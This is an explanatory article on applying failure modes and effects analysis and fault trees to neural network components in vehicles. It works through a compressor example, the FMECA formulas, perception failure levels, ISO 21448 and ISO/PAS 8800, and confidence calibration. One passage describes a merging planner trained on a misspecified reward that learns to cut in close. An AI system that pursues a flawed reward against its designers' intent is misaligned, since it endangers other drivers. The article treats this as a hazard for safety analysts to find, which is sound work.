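# Failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees for neural network components

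## What do FMEA and fault trees claim, and what do the claims assume?

Engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis to look for ways a machine could cause an accident. In an FMEA, the analyst goes through the machine part by part, lists every distinct way each part can fail to do its job (a failure mode), and traces the effect of each failure on the whole machine. In a fault tree, the analyst starts with one accident (the top event) and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. US aviation and nuclear power regulators require fault trees, according to *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a formal logic for querying them.

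Engineers designed both methods for hardware. They now also have to apply them to neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples and increasingly handle perception and some decisions in vehicles. In *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), the German car industry association VDA counts AI models among the software that car makers must analyse, and complains that they still mostly use methods made for hardware. Whether that can work depends on what the analyses are meant to show about a part such as a relay or a valve, and on what must be true of the part for the results to hold.

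### Military origins

FMEA came out of US military procurement. IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* dates the first formal version to 1949, in a procedure numbered MIL-P-1629, and treats MIL-STD-1629A of 1980 as a later revision. (FMECA is FMEA plus a criticality analysis, which ranks the failure modes by how often they occur and how much harm they do.) *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), from the Reliability Analysis Center, a Defense Department information centre, instead credits NASA with the invention. NASA was founded in 1958, so it can't have invented FMEA if the 1949 date is right. The cover of the 1980 standard doesn't settle the question, because it lists only predecessors from 1974 and 1977.

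The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) became the common model. By 1993 the vast majority of such analyses followed it, according to the Reliability Analysis Center. The Department withdrew it in August 1998, though sources differ on the day. Standards.ie's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980), gives the 4th, and Richard Harpster gives the 24th in a 2024 reader's comment on Quality Digest. Harpster thinks the Department withdrew the standard because it did not work, but the notice he quotes only refers users to other national and international documents. He adds that the standard still appears as a requirement in military quotations.

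The origin of the fault tree is clearer. Ericson (1999), in slides on the method's history, credits H. Watson of Bell Laboratories, who developed it with A. Mearns around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of Minuteman, a US nuclear missile kept ready in underground silos. The laboratory's study is dated 15 September 1962. Boeing then applied the method to the whole weapon. Under Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, seven contractors each draw the trees for their own equipment, and an integrating contractor combines them. The top events were a faulty launch and an inadvertent launch. For its sample tree, Boeing defined an inadvertent launch as, at minimum, the silo cover coming off and the first stage igniting.

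Fault trees are attractive because they let an analyst use the frequencies of small failures, which occur often enough to count, to compute the frequency of an event that has never occurred.

### One row of a worksheet

One example is a workshop compressor that fills a steel tank with air. When the pressure reaches its limit, a pressure switch sends a signal, a relay opens the motor circuit, and the compressor stops. If the compressor keeps running, a relief valve opens and lets the air out. The analyst gives each failure mode of each part its own row, with three ranks from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, as is common in industry. One row for the relay could read as follows:

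| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Motor relay: opens the motor circuit on a signal from the pressure switch |
| Failure mode | Contacts stay closed after the signal to open |
| Cause | Arcing has welded the contacts together |
| Local effect | Current still flows to the motor |
| Effect one level up | Compressor keeps running |
| End effect | Pressure passes the limit; the tank bursts if the relief valve also sticks |
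| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection | 6 |

To find the failure modes, the analyst asks how the part's output could differ from what it is supposed to be. The Department of Defense gives a checklist of typical conditions: operation too early, no operation when it is due, intermittent operation, failure to stop when a stop is due, loss of output, and degraded output. The welded relay is a failure to stop. These six entries help the analyst to be thorough. A seventh covers any other failure condition that the particular system may have, which makes the checklist complete by definition but doesn't help the analyst find those conditions.

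To fill in the effect columns, the analyst generally treats each failure as the only one in the system. Under that rule, the welded relay leads only to an afternoon's repair, because the relief valve works. A relief valve stuck shut has no effect, because nothing else has failed that would require it to open. The Department added exceptions to address this problem. If a failure gives no sign of itself, the analyst must also consider a second failure that could make the result catastrophic. When a safety device or backup fails, the analyst must also assume the condition it is meant to handle. The worksheet must show which end effects require two failures.

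The military version has four severity categories, from Category I (may cause death or the loss of the weapon system) down to Category IV (unscheduled repair). The analyst assigns them by the worst potential consequence. In the detection column, the analyst describes how an operator would notice the failure, such as by a warning light, or writes "none". The industrial version instead ranks detection by how likely the existing checks are to miss the problem, so a high number is bad.

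Many industrial users multiply the three ranks into a risk priority number and work through the rows from the highest number down. For the relay, the number is 9 × 3 × 6 = 162. This method is convenient, but the arithmetic is hard to defend. If another row covers a pressure gauge that becomes hard to read, with severity 4, occurrence 7 and detection 6, its number is 168. Users would then address the gauge before the failure that can burst the tank.

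The ranks do not carry enough information to show that the gauge matters more because its failure happens so much more often. Severity 9 is worse than severity 4, but the scale does not define how much worse. Squaring every severity rank would keep the severities in the same order, but the relay would then score 81 × 3 × 6 = 1,458 and the gauge 16 × 7 × 6 = 672, reversing their priority without any new information about either part. The 1,000 possible combinations of ranks also yield only 120 different products, so very different risks end up with the same number.

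### The criticality formula

The military criticality analysis does better on this point, at least on paper, because it multiplies quantities that have units. For each failure mode the Department of Defense defines a criticality number:

$$C_m = \beta \, \alpha \, \lambda_p \, t$$

Here $\lambda_p$ is the part's failure rate and $t$ is the duration of the mission phase, so $\lambda_p t$ is the part's expected number of failures in that phase. The failure mode ratio $\alpha$ is the share of those failures that take this form. The effect probability $\beta$ is the chance that the failure mode, if it occurs, leads to the loss named in its severity category. $\beta$ is 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable loss, and at most 0.1 for a possible loss.

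The Department's worked example starts from a base rate of 0.10 failures per million hours. Correction factors for application (1.5), environment (40) and quality (1.2) raise it to 7.2. The part has three failure modes. Two are in severity Category II and account for 0.3 and 0.2 of the failures; the third is in Category IV and accounts for 0.5. With $\beta$ = 0.5 and a phase of one hour, the Category II modes contribute 0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 = 1.08 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 7.2 = 0.72, for a total of 1.80 failures of this severity per million hours.

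The three ratios sum to one, and the Department notes that they will do so if the analyst has listed all potential failure modes of the part. But the sum is no evidence that the list is complete, because an analyst who divides the known failures among the known modes will always get ratios that sum to one. Suppose the part has a fourth mode, in Category I, which makes up a fifth of its failures and which nobody has thought of. The true ratios of the three listed modes are then 0.24, 0.16 and 0.40, but the analyst will still write down 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The Category II figure will be 1.80 when it should be 1.44, and the Category I figure, which should be 0.72 if $\beta$ is again 0.5, will be missing from the sheet.

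Much of the rest is judgement too. By definition, $\beta$ is the analyst's estimate, and $\alpha$ is also an estimate when data on the failure modes are missing. The Department therefore told users to treat criticality numbers only as indicators of relative priority. The 1.80 should not be read as a prediction of what would happen in a fleet.

### A small fault tree

A fault tree for the same compressor has two gates. The top event is the tank bursting from overpressure. Boeing's rule, in the aircraft manual *Fault Tree for Safety*, is that an event goes under an OR gate if it causes the next event up by itself. Otherwise, the analyst works out which events are necessary and sufficient and joins them with an AND gate.

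The tank bursts if the compressor fails to stop and the relief valve fails to open. That is the AND gate. The compressor fails to stop if the relay contacts weld together or if the pressure switch gives no signal. That is the OR gate. The relay, the switch and the valve are the basic events, at which the analyst stops breaking things down. In symbols:

burst = (relay welds OR switch silent) AND valve stuck

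A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it also causes the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {relay, valve} and {switch, valve}. All three failures together would also burst the tank, but that set is not minimal, because the tank would still burst without the relay failure or without the switch failure.

Now the numbers, invented for the example and valid for one year of use. Let the relay weld with probability 0.002 and the switch fall silent with probability 0.003, and let the valve be stuck with probability 0.01 when the pressure reaches it. Nicoletti and colleagues give the general recipe. Write $b_i = 1$ if basic event $i$ has happened and 0 if not, and let $p_i$ be its probability. Then go through all combinations $b$ that cause the top event and add up their probabilities:

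$$P(\text{top}) = \sum_{b\,\text{causes top}} \;\prod_i \big[\, b_i p_i + (1-b_i)(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

Three combinations of failures cause a burst. The probability that the relay and valve fail but the switch doesn't is 0.002 × 0.997 × 0.01, or 1.994 × 10⁻⁵. The probability that the switch and valve fail but the relay doesn't is 2.994 × 10⁻⁵, and the probability that all three fail is 0.006 × 10⁻⁵. The total is 4.994 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly one burst in 20,000 years of use. Adding the probabilities of the two minimal cut sets gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, which slightly overestimates the risk but is close enough for most purposes.

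A fault's probability depends as much on how long the fault lasts as on how often it starts. In the Minuteman plan, Boeing assumed that a failure lasted 48 hours if normal maintenance would find and repair it, and the whole maintenance period if no monitoring would detect it. A relief valve tested every month therefore has a much lower failure probability than the same valve left untouched for ten years.

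An FMEA can supply data for a fault tree like this one, and the Reliability Analysis Center lists this among the uses of FMEA, but it can't replace the tree. The worksheet rows provide the basic events, but apart from the exceptions for hidden failures and backups, they cover one failure at a time, so most of the AND gates have to come from another source. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) has a section headed with the warning that FMEAs cannot be combined to make a fault tree.

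### Two qualitative claims and a number

An engineer who signs off these analyses normally makes two qualitative claims. The first is that the team has considered every failure mode. The second is that no single failure causes the top event, meaning that every minimal cut set in the fault tree has at least two members, as is the case for the compressor.

It is hard to tell how strong the claim about every failure mode is meant to be. Within a few pages, the Department of Defense's 1980 standard refers to "all modes of failure", "all probable failures" within specified ground rules, and "all predictable failure modes". A diligent team can cover all predictable modes, but to claim that it had covered all modes, it would also have to know that there were no others. The claim about single failures has the same problem, because the tree contains only the cut sets that someone drew.

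The quantitative claim is that the top event is rarer than a stated limit. If the limit for the compressor were one burst in 10,000 years, 4.994 × 10⁻⁵ per year would be about half the limit. A limit also has to specify the exposure it covers. Boeing set its objective for inadvertent launch over the system life of a whole squadron, and its objective for faulty launch per launch.

Engineers have disagreed about whether such numbers are worth having. Stamatelatos and colleagues recall that an early Apollo calculation put the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely unacceptably low. In response, NASA gave up on numbers and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry turned towards numbers after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and in 1981 its US regulator published the handbook that became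 the leading source on fault tree methods.

Boeing later reported that the US Air Force rated Minuteman the "safest" missile of its class in the inventory. Boeing built much of the missile, so its report deserves some skepticism. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence that the risk was very small, since a missile with a hundred times the risk would most likely have the same record. Boeing's more modest claim, that a fault tree helps find a design's weak points with or without numbers, seems much stronger than its case from the safety rating.

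### What has to be true for the claims to hold

Both methods require a team to write down a finite list of failure modes. This is reasonable for a relay, because its coil and few contacts can physically fail in only so many ways, and engineers have decades of broken relays to study. Confidence is already lower for software. VDA writes that FMEA has methodological limitations for software, and that no analysis can identify all risks, so the aim must be to cover the most critical ones. The Department of Defense stated in 1980 that its standard did not apply to software.

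The calculations assume constant failure rates, since multiplying a single $\lambda_p$ by a time treats the part as failing at the same rate in the last hour as in the first. ReliaSoft's *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* lists this assumption as one of the standard's limitations. Boeing's analysts gave components failure rates that changed from take-off to cruise to landing, because an aircraft engine fails more often at full power than at idle. They also acknowledged that the Navy's and the Air Force's maintenance records did not provide complete data by failure mode and stress level.

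Failure rates that vary are still usable if somebody knows how they vary. In the Department's worked example, the environment alone multiplies the failure rate by 40. That factor comes from a handbook based on records of the same kinds of part in the same kinds of place. Without such a source, the analyst has a rate for the test bench and no way to convert it into a rate for the field.

To fill in the worksheet, the analyst must also be able to trace each failure's effects along a block diagram, from the part to the assembly to the whole system. This works if each part has a stated function and the analyst knows what the next part does with a wrong input. Boeing made it a ground rule that the baseline for the analysis is the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated. The analyst therefore assumes the design is right and counts departures from it as failures. An accident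 in which every part works as designed has no obvious place in the fault tree.

Finally, multiplying probabilities at the AND gate is correct only if the basic events are independent, or if the analyst has included their common causes in the tree. Suppose the compressor's pressure switch and relief valve sit on the same short pipe, and ice blocks that pipe in one winter out of a thousand. The switch then senses nothing and the valve cannot vent. Ice is a minimal cut set with a single member, so the claim about single failures is false. The probability of a burst rises from 0.00005 to about 0.00105 a year, about ten times the limit. The original tree was right about the relay, the switch and the valve, but it left out the ice. This is a common-cause failure, and two neural networks that learned from similar examples may have one too.

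### What a neural network is, for these purposes

A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output. What it does depends on its weights, often millions of numbers or more. A training program sets these weights, rather than an engineer. It runs the network on many examples with known answers and adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to those answers. Engineers then test the network on examples they held back. This gives them a measured error rate but no written rule for what makes a shape a pedestrian, so an FMEA analyst lacks the detailed statement of function that fills the first column for a relay.

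The two relevant kinds of network are perception networks, which turn sensor data into detections, classes or positions of objects, and decision networks, which choose or recommend an action.

Most classification networks also output a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each possible class. This score comes from the same weights as the answer, so engineers have to check it against data before using it as a probability in a fault tree. They can treat a score of 0.95 as a 0.05 probability of error only if about 95 in 100 answers with that score turn out to be correct.

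The operating domain, called the operational design domain in standards, is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. It corresponds only loosely to the environmental profile in a military FMEA, because a relay's profile needs a few quantities such as temperature and vibration, whereas a camera image can vary in more ways than anyone can write down. Two images that both count as "motorway, daylight, dry" may have little in common.

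A measured error rate holds for inputs like those in the test. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs from those on which engineers trained and tested the network. New headlight designs, a different camera lens or a city with unfamiliar road markings can cause it, both inside and outside the operating domain. The network's error rate can then rise even though its weights stay the same and it still computes the formula that the engineers approved. No handbook gives a π-factor for calculating the increase.

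## What counts as a failure mode of a neural network?

A relay can fail because its contacts have worn, but a neural network's weights don't wear out. Once engineers stop training it, the network is a fixed formula that gives the same output every time it gets the same input. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies this to aircraft, noting that a network that gets an image wrong once will get it wrong every time that image comes back. Engineers call such failures systematic, as opposed to the random failures of parts that break.

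Ordinary software also fails systematically. Aviation guidelines therefore call for more rigorous development when a failure would have worse consequences, so that developers find and correct their errors, rather than assigning software a failure probability. This approach works poorly for a neural network, because the network can give a wrong answer without anyone having made an error they could correct.

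### Where the randomness comes from

A network's failures look random only because its inputs vary. Pai turns this into a formula for the failure probability of a network $f$:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of all possible inputs and $\Pr(x)$ is the probability that the next input is $x$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network answers $x$ wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The formula therefore adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. The indicator is fixed once training ends, so the only randomness is in which input comes next.

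A network's failure probability depends on the conditions it operates in as well as on the network itself. Suppose 90% of the images from a car's camera show clear daylight, 9% show dusk and 1% show fog, and the network misclassifies 0.1% of the daylight images, 1% of the dusk images and 20% of the fog images. The failure probability is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0038 per image. In a valley where 81% of the images show daylight, 9% show dusk and 10% show fog, the same network's failure probability is 0.0217, nearly six times as high.

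The mix of failures also changes. If half of the wrong answers in daylight and at dusk are missed objects, and all of the wrong answers in fog are, then missed objects make up 76% of the failures on the original road and 96% in the valley. This share is the failure mode ratio $\alpha$ in the military criticality formula. Analysts treat it as a property of the part, but for a network it changes with the weather.

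Nobody can evaluate the formula exactly, because the probabilities of individual images and the network's errors on unchecked images are usually unknown. As Pai notes, engineers can only estimate the failure probability from test data, or put a bound on it that holds with a stated probability. The formula also counts every wrong answer as a failure, whether the network misses a pedestrian in the road or one behind a fence.

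A failure probability is a long-run frequency, so it doesn't show the order in which failures occur. If a network misses a pedestrian in one camera frame, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, because frames taken a fraction of a second apart are almost identical. Two misses in a row are then far more likely than the square of the failure probability.

Pai still uses the formula in a fault tree for an aircraft braking aid. One basic event in the tree represents insufficient performance rather than a broken part, which Pai acknowledges departs from conventional practice.

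### One missed pedestrian at five levels

*Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu, General Motors, 2020) points out that engineers can sort software failure modes by function, location, symptom, behaviour or cause, and at any level from the whole system down to a single memory operation. For a neural network, the choice of level changes what the FMEA worksheet looks like.

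Take a car that approaches a crossing in fog. A pedestrian has bent down to pick up a bag. The perception network reports no pedestrian, and the car doesn't brake. An analyst could put the failure mode at any of five levels:

| Level | Failure mode | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Missed detection | Bent pedestrian in fog | Car does not brake |
| Input condition | Bent pedestrian in fog | Weather, a dropped bag | Missed detection |
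| Model | Poor generalisation to bent postures | Few such images in the training data | Missed detection when a bent pedestrian appears |
| Training process | Data team photographs only upright people | Collection plan omits posture | Poor generalisation |
| Hardware | Flipped bit in a stored weight | Radiation or ageing memory | Changed formula, possibly a missed detection |

The missed detection is the failure mode in the output row and an effect in three other rows. Poor generalisation, meaning poor performance on inputs that differ from the training examples, is a failure mode when analysing the model and an effect when analysing the data collection. The flipped bit is an alternative explanation for the missed detection, because it could produce the same miss when the pedestrian is upright and in daylight.

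None of these placements is wrong, but mixing them leads to arithmetic errors. If "missed detection" and "bent pedestrian in fog" are both inputs to the same OR gate, the tree counts some accidents twice. The condition belongs below the missed detection, together with the network's weakness. An AND gate is the natural way to join them because the miss requires both: fog causes no misses if the network copes with it, and neither does poor detection of bent postures if nobody bends down.

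The level at which a failure mode is described also affects the choice of remedy. A row about missed detections suggests adding a second sensor. A row about fog suggests excluding fog from the operating domain, and one about data collection suggests a process FMEA, which covers how the product is made rather than the product itself.

### From wrong boxes to flipped bits

Failure modes seem most orderly at the output level, because engineers choose the output format and so know how the output can be wrong. An object detector draws a box around each object and labels the object with a class. It can miss an object, report one that isn't there (a false alarm), assign the wrong class (a misclassification), put the box in the wrong place, or produce its output too late.

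Even these modes are not sharply defined. Hu worked with Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that gives each object a score for each of 21 classes, and discarded detections that scored below a threshold. An object can therefore be missed even though the network drew a good box around it, because its score was slightly too low. Lowering the threshold would recover some missed objects but cause more false alarms.

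Hu measured errors by comparing each detection with a reference description of what is really there. The match is the overlap of the two boxes (their shared area divided by the total area they cover) multiplied by the similarity of their classes. A car reported where the reference has a truck scores 0.9 for class. If the boxes overlap by 0.8, the match is 0.72, and Hu counts the truck as 28% missed. The score therefore combines wrong positions, wrong classes and missed detections in one number. The class similarities are adjustable. In Hu's sample table, "person" matches an adult and a child equally well, so confusing the two does not count as an error. A safety analyst who expects children to run into the road might want a different table.

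Hu lists four failure modes: corner cases, missing data, frozen data and late answers. A corner case is mainly an input that the training examples did not cover, but it can also be a training example that the model still gets wrong, because training reduces the average error and can leave individual errors in place. The term therefore covers both an input condition and a weakness of the model. To produce corner cases, Hu took a detector trained on a public image collection and ran it, without adaptation, on images from a General Motors test vehicle. That is closer to a distribution shift across the whole data set than to a few odd images, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare cases on familiar roads.

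The other three entries are ordinary computing faults, which the traditional FMEA checklist handles well:

- Missing data can result from a communication error or a memory crash. Hu imitated it by filling one layer of the network with zeros.
- Frozen data means that the network receives an old image again, usually because of a fault in the sensor or the connection. The network may then answer correctly about a scene that has passed. At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 14 metres in a second.
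- Late answers can come from memory leaks or from programs that block one another.

A simple program can measure signs of these faults. An all-black image has no variation, a frozen image doesn't change from frame to frame, and a delay can be timed with a clock. Hu had no such sign for corner cases and needed the reference, which the experiment treated as true. A car on the road has no perfect reference, which is also why a network's error rate can rise without any error signal.

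Hu wrote that no comprehensive FMEA of perception software existed at the time, and that almost all related studies dealt only with corner cases.

At the hardware level, failures are random in the traditional sense. Munir (2026), in the Polytechnic University of Turin master's thesis *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, corrupted the weights of YOLOP, a network that detects objects, marks the drivable area and traces lane lines in one pass. For each pattern of corruption, Munir ran 385 of 204,000 possible scenarios and compared the results with those of the intact network.

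Corrupting a whole row of weights, or weights in a scattered pattern called "shattered glass", did much more damage than corrupting a single point. Lane lines were affected most, while the confidence of object detections was affected comparatively little. The faults typically distorted the network's picture of the road and only rarely caused a sudden loss of all detections. An FMEA that lists only "network stops" as the effect of a memory fault would therefore miss most of these failures.

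Munir mainly added random noise to the weights and supplemented this with bit flips, so the results depend on how closely the noise resembles real memory faults. The share of corruptions that make the output unusable corresponds to $\beta$, the probability that a failure has the stated effect. For a criticality analysis, the analyst also needs the memory's failure rate, which manufacturers know how to measure because memory is a physical part.

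### Networks that choose actions

A perception network's answer can be checked against a fact, such as whether there is a pedestrian at the crossing. For a decision network, several actions may be acceptable. A car joining a motorway, for example, can slow down and go behind a lorry or speed up and go ahead of it. To use Pai's formula here, an analyst has to replace "differs from the correct answer" with "lies outside the set of acceptable actions", and somebody has to define that set for every situation. Much of the difficulty is then in defining the set, because the smallest acceptable gap depends on the road surface, the brakes of the car behind and the patience of its driver.

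A decision network also changes its own future inputs. If it steers slightly too far left, the next image comes from a position slightly too far left. Suppose engineers train a steering network on recordings of a good driver, and that it errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while the car is in positions the recordings cover. In the worst case, one error takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later step goes wrong too. An error at step $t$ of $T$ then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, and the expected number of wrong steps is at most

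$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is about 5 wrong steps per run. If errors had no influence on later inputs, the expected number would be 0.1. A controller that recovers from small errors will do far better than the bound, but a test on recordings alone can't show whether it recovers, because in a recording the network's mistakes don't move the car.

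The goal itself can also be wrong. Engineers often train decision networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program lets the network act, usually in simulation, and adjusts the weights to increase a numerical reward. If the reward for merging counts speed and collisions but not how hard other drivers have to brake, training will favour a network that cuts in close. Its actions will score highly on the reward but won't be what the designers wanted. Searching for departures from the specification won't find this failure, because the specification itself is wrong.

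The table below applies the checklist from the Defense Department's 1980 standard to a hypothetical merging planner, a network that sends steering and speed commands ten times a second.

| Checklist entry | Failure mode of the merging planner |
|---|---|
| Operation too early | Starts to merge before the gap has opened |
| No operation when due | Stays in the slip lane until it ends |
| Intermittent operation | Starts and abandons the manoeuvre repeatedly |
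| Failure to stop when due | Continues to merge after the gap has closed |
| Loss of output | Sends no command in time; the car keeps following the last one |
| Degraded output | Steers the right way but too weakly; the car straddles two lanes |
| Other | Sends acceptable commands that lead to a position with no safe way out |

Six entries on the old checklist translate easily, because they describe timing and strength, which matter for any device that acts. The accumulated error and the bad reward fit less well. An analyst might record cutting in close as "too early", but that row would not include the cause, and an analyst who blamed timing would look for the wrong remedy. The planner that drives into a dead end belongs under the catch-all entry, because no single command in the sequence is a failure.

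### Failures in which nothing breaks

ISO 26262, the established car standard, covers functional safety, meaning the risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. This leaves a gap when a fully trained network misses a pedestrian even though the hardware is intact and the program runs correctly. Boeing's old ground rule that the design is correct leaves the same gap. Driver assistance made this a practical problem, because a camera system can work exactly as built and still fail to recognise an obstacle in low sun.

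The International Organization for Standardization therefore created a separate category, the functional insufficiency. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, divides it into insufficiencies of specification, where the stated requirements were inadequate, and performance insufficiencies, where a component doesn't perform well enough. The standard excludes faults that ISO 26262 already covers, but includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

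The missed pedestrian could be classified in any of these ways. If the requirements cover only upright pedestrians, the specification is insufficient. If they include detection in every posture, the network's performance is insufficient. If a flipped bit caused the miss, it is a fault under ISO 26262. The cut-in planner is a specification problem if the reward counts as part of the specification. ISO (2022) also includes a model of sensing, planning and acting, so the category covers more than cameras.

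*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm, 2026) gives an example in which the two standards lead to different results. In the example, a feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The perception system mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway, so the car offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

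Under ISO 26262, the hazard was rated S2 for severity (severe injuries, survival probable), E2 for exposure (low probability) and C2 for controllability (a driver can normally prevent harm). That combination is labelled QM (quality management), which brings no specific safety requirements. The ISO 21448 assessment has no column for exposure, so the rarity of the situation can't lower the rating. Because severity and controllability were both above zero, the remaining risk had to be examined, and for the sake of the example it was assumed to be too high. The case shows that an analysis of malfunctions can dismiss a hazard that deserves a second look, but it gives no evidence of how dangerous the feature is.

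Analysts can record such failures under the new category, but they still have to find them condition by condition, without help from the definition.

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is in force. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and has since withdrawn it. ISO is preparing a second edition to replace the 2022 one, and work on a draft began in July 2026.

### Safety analysis in the AI standards

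Two further documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies to all industries. It covers AI used inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI used to develop safety functions. These cases are very different for an FMEA. Analysts already know how to treat a conventional speed limiter on an AI-controlled robot, for example, even if they don't know how to treat the AI.

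TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into classes, partly by how far existing standards apply to them. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, and under ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), ISO 26262 alone can be enough for some AI technology. Whether existing standards are enough is a sensible first question for an analyst, since "AI" can mean anything from a small formula with a handful of inputs to a network that processes camera images.

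ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, still lists it as current, but a technical specification with the same main title, TS 22440, is being developed. The project entry from DIN, the German standards body, titled *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 of TS 22440 as requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance, and Part 3 will give examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*) closed in April 2026.

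ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's document on AI in road vehicles, goes further into safety analysis. It keeps the existing split between two standards, applying an adapted ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and an extended ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies. According to ISO, its scope covers three sources of risk in AI components: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. These sources, connected by a causal model, come close to the levels in the pedestrian example.

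The ISO document has a chapter on the safety analysis of AI systems, which focuses on insufficiencies and includes analysis based on test results. Some of a network's failure modes only come to light when engineers test it, whereas the analyst could fill in most of the compressor's worksheet from drawings before anyone built the machine. A separate part of the document covers the training level through the safety analysis of data sets.

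According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the analysis has to detect faults and errors that could violate the safety requirements, find their causes, and support measures against them. They list FMEA and fault trees among the suitable methods. The worked example in ISO's annex uses a different method, STPA, which starts from unsafe control actions instead of failed parts. ISO also concedes that the field is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so each project must make its own safety argument. ISO leaves the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle to other standards.

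The document may soon change. ISO published it in December 2024 and marked it for revision in February 2026. A month later, ISO abandoned *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, a proposal for general requirements. In June 2026, work began on TR 25016, a technical report that will apply the existing document to automotive use cases.

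## How do overconfidence and silent degradation enter the analyses?

Missed detections, misclassifications and late answers are all ways a network's output can be wrong. Engineers also worry about overconfidence and silent degradation, but these are not new kinds of wrong output. Giving either one its own row in the worksheet would hide how it causes harm.

### Where they belong in the worksheet

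Suppose a perception network classifies a pedestrian as a signpost, and the car slows down whenever a nearby object has a confidence score below 0.8. If the signpost gets a score of 0.55, the car slows down and the mistake probably does no harm. If it gets 0.97, the car drives on. The failure mode is the same misclassification both times. The high score does its damage by defeating the check, so overconfidence belongs in the detection column of the row for misclassification. (A person watching a display is no better as a check if the display shows the same high score.)

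An analyst who relied on the check might have ranked detection at 2. With severity 9 and occurrence 3, the risk priority number would then be 54. If the network is usually confident when it is wrong, a detection rank of 8 is more realistic, and the number becomes 216.

Overconfidence deserves its own row if another component uses the confidence score as a measurement. For example, a tracking program may use the score to decide how much weight to give the camera and the radar. An inflated score then shifts the tracked position even if the predicted class is right. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, warn that bad confidence values can disrupt tracking and planning in this way.

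Silent degradation affects the occurrence column. If a network missed one pedestrian in 1,000 last year and misses one in 200 this year, the list of failure modes needs no new entry, but its rates are out of date and nothing alerts the analyst.

The effect on a fault tree also depends on how long the degradation lasts, as with any hidden fault. If a network's error rate jumps from 2% to 10% in the middle of the year and engineers discover the change at the annual revision, the average error rate for the year is 6%. If they discover it within a month, the average is at most about 2.7%.

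### Measuring overconfidence

A network is calibrated if its scores match the rates at which it is right. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers sort the answers into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\,\big|$$

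Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ is the total number, $\text{conf}_b$ is the average score in the bin and $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that is correct. An invented detector with 1,000 detections could give these results:

| Score | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
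| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| All | 1,000 | | 0.75 | | ECE = 0.090 |

For a safety check, the top bin matters more than the average. Of the 250 wrong detections in the table, 70 have a score above 0.9. A check that accepts every detection with a score above 0.9 therefore lets 28% of the errors through, which the ECE of 0.09 does not show. ECE also ignores the sign of each gap, so an underconfident network can have the same ECE as an overconfident one.

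A low ECE isn't enough either. A detector that gave every detection a score of 0.75 and was right 75% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

A missed detection usually has no score. Beemelmanns and colleagues use the version of the formula for object detectors, in which $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of reported objects that are really there. The calculation leaves out any pedestrian the detector never reported, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss people.

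### Calibration when the inputs change

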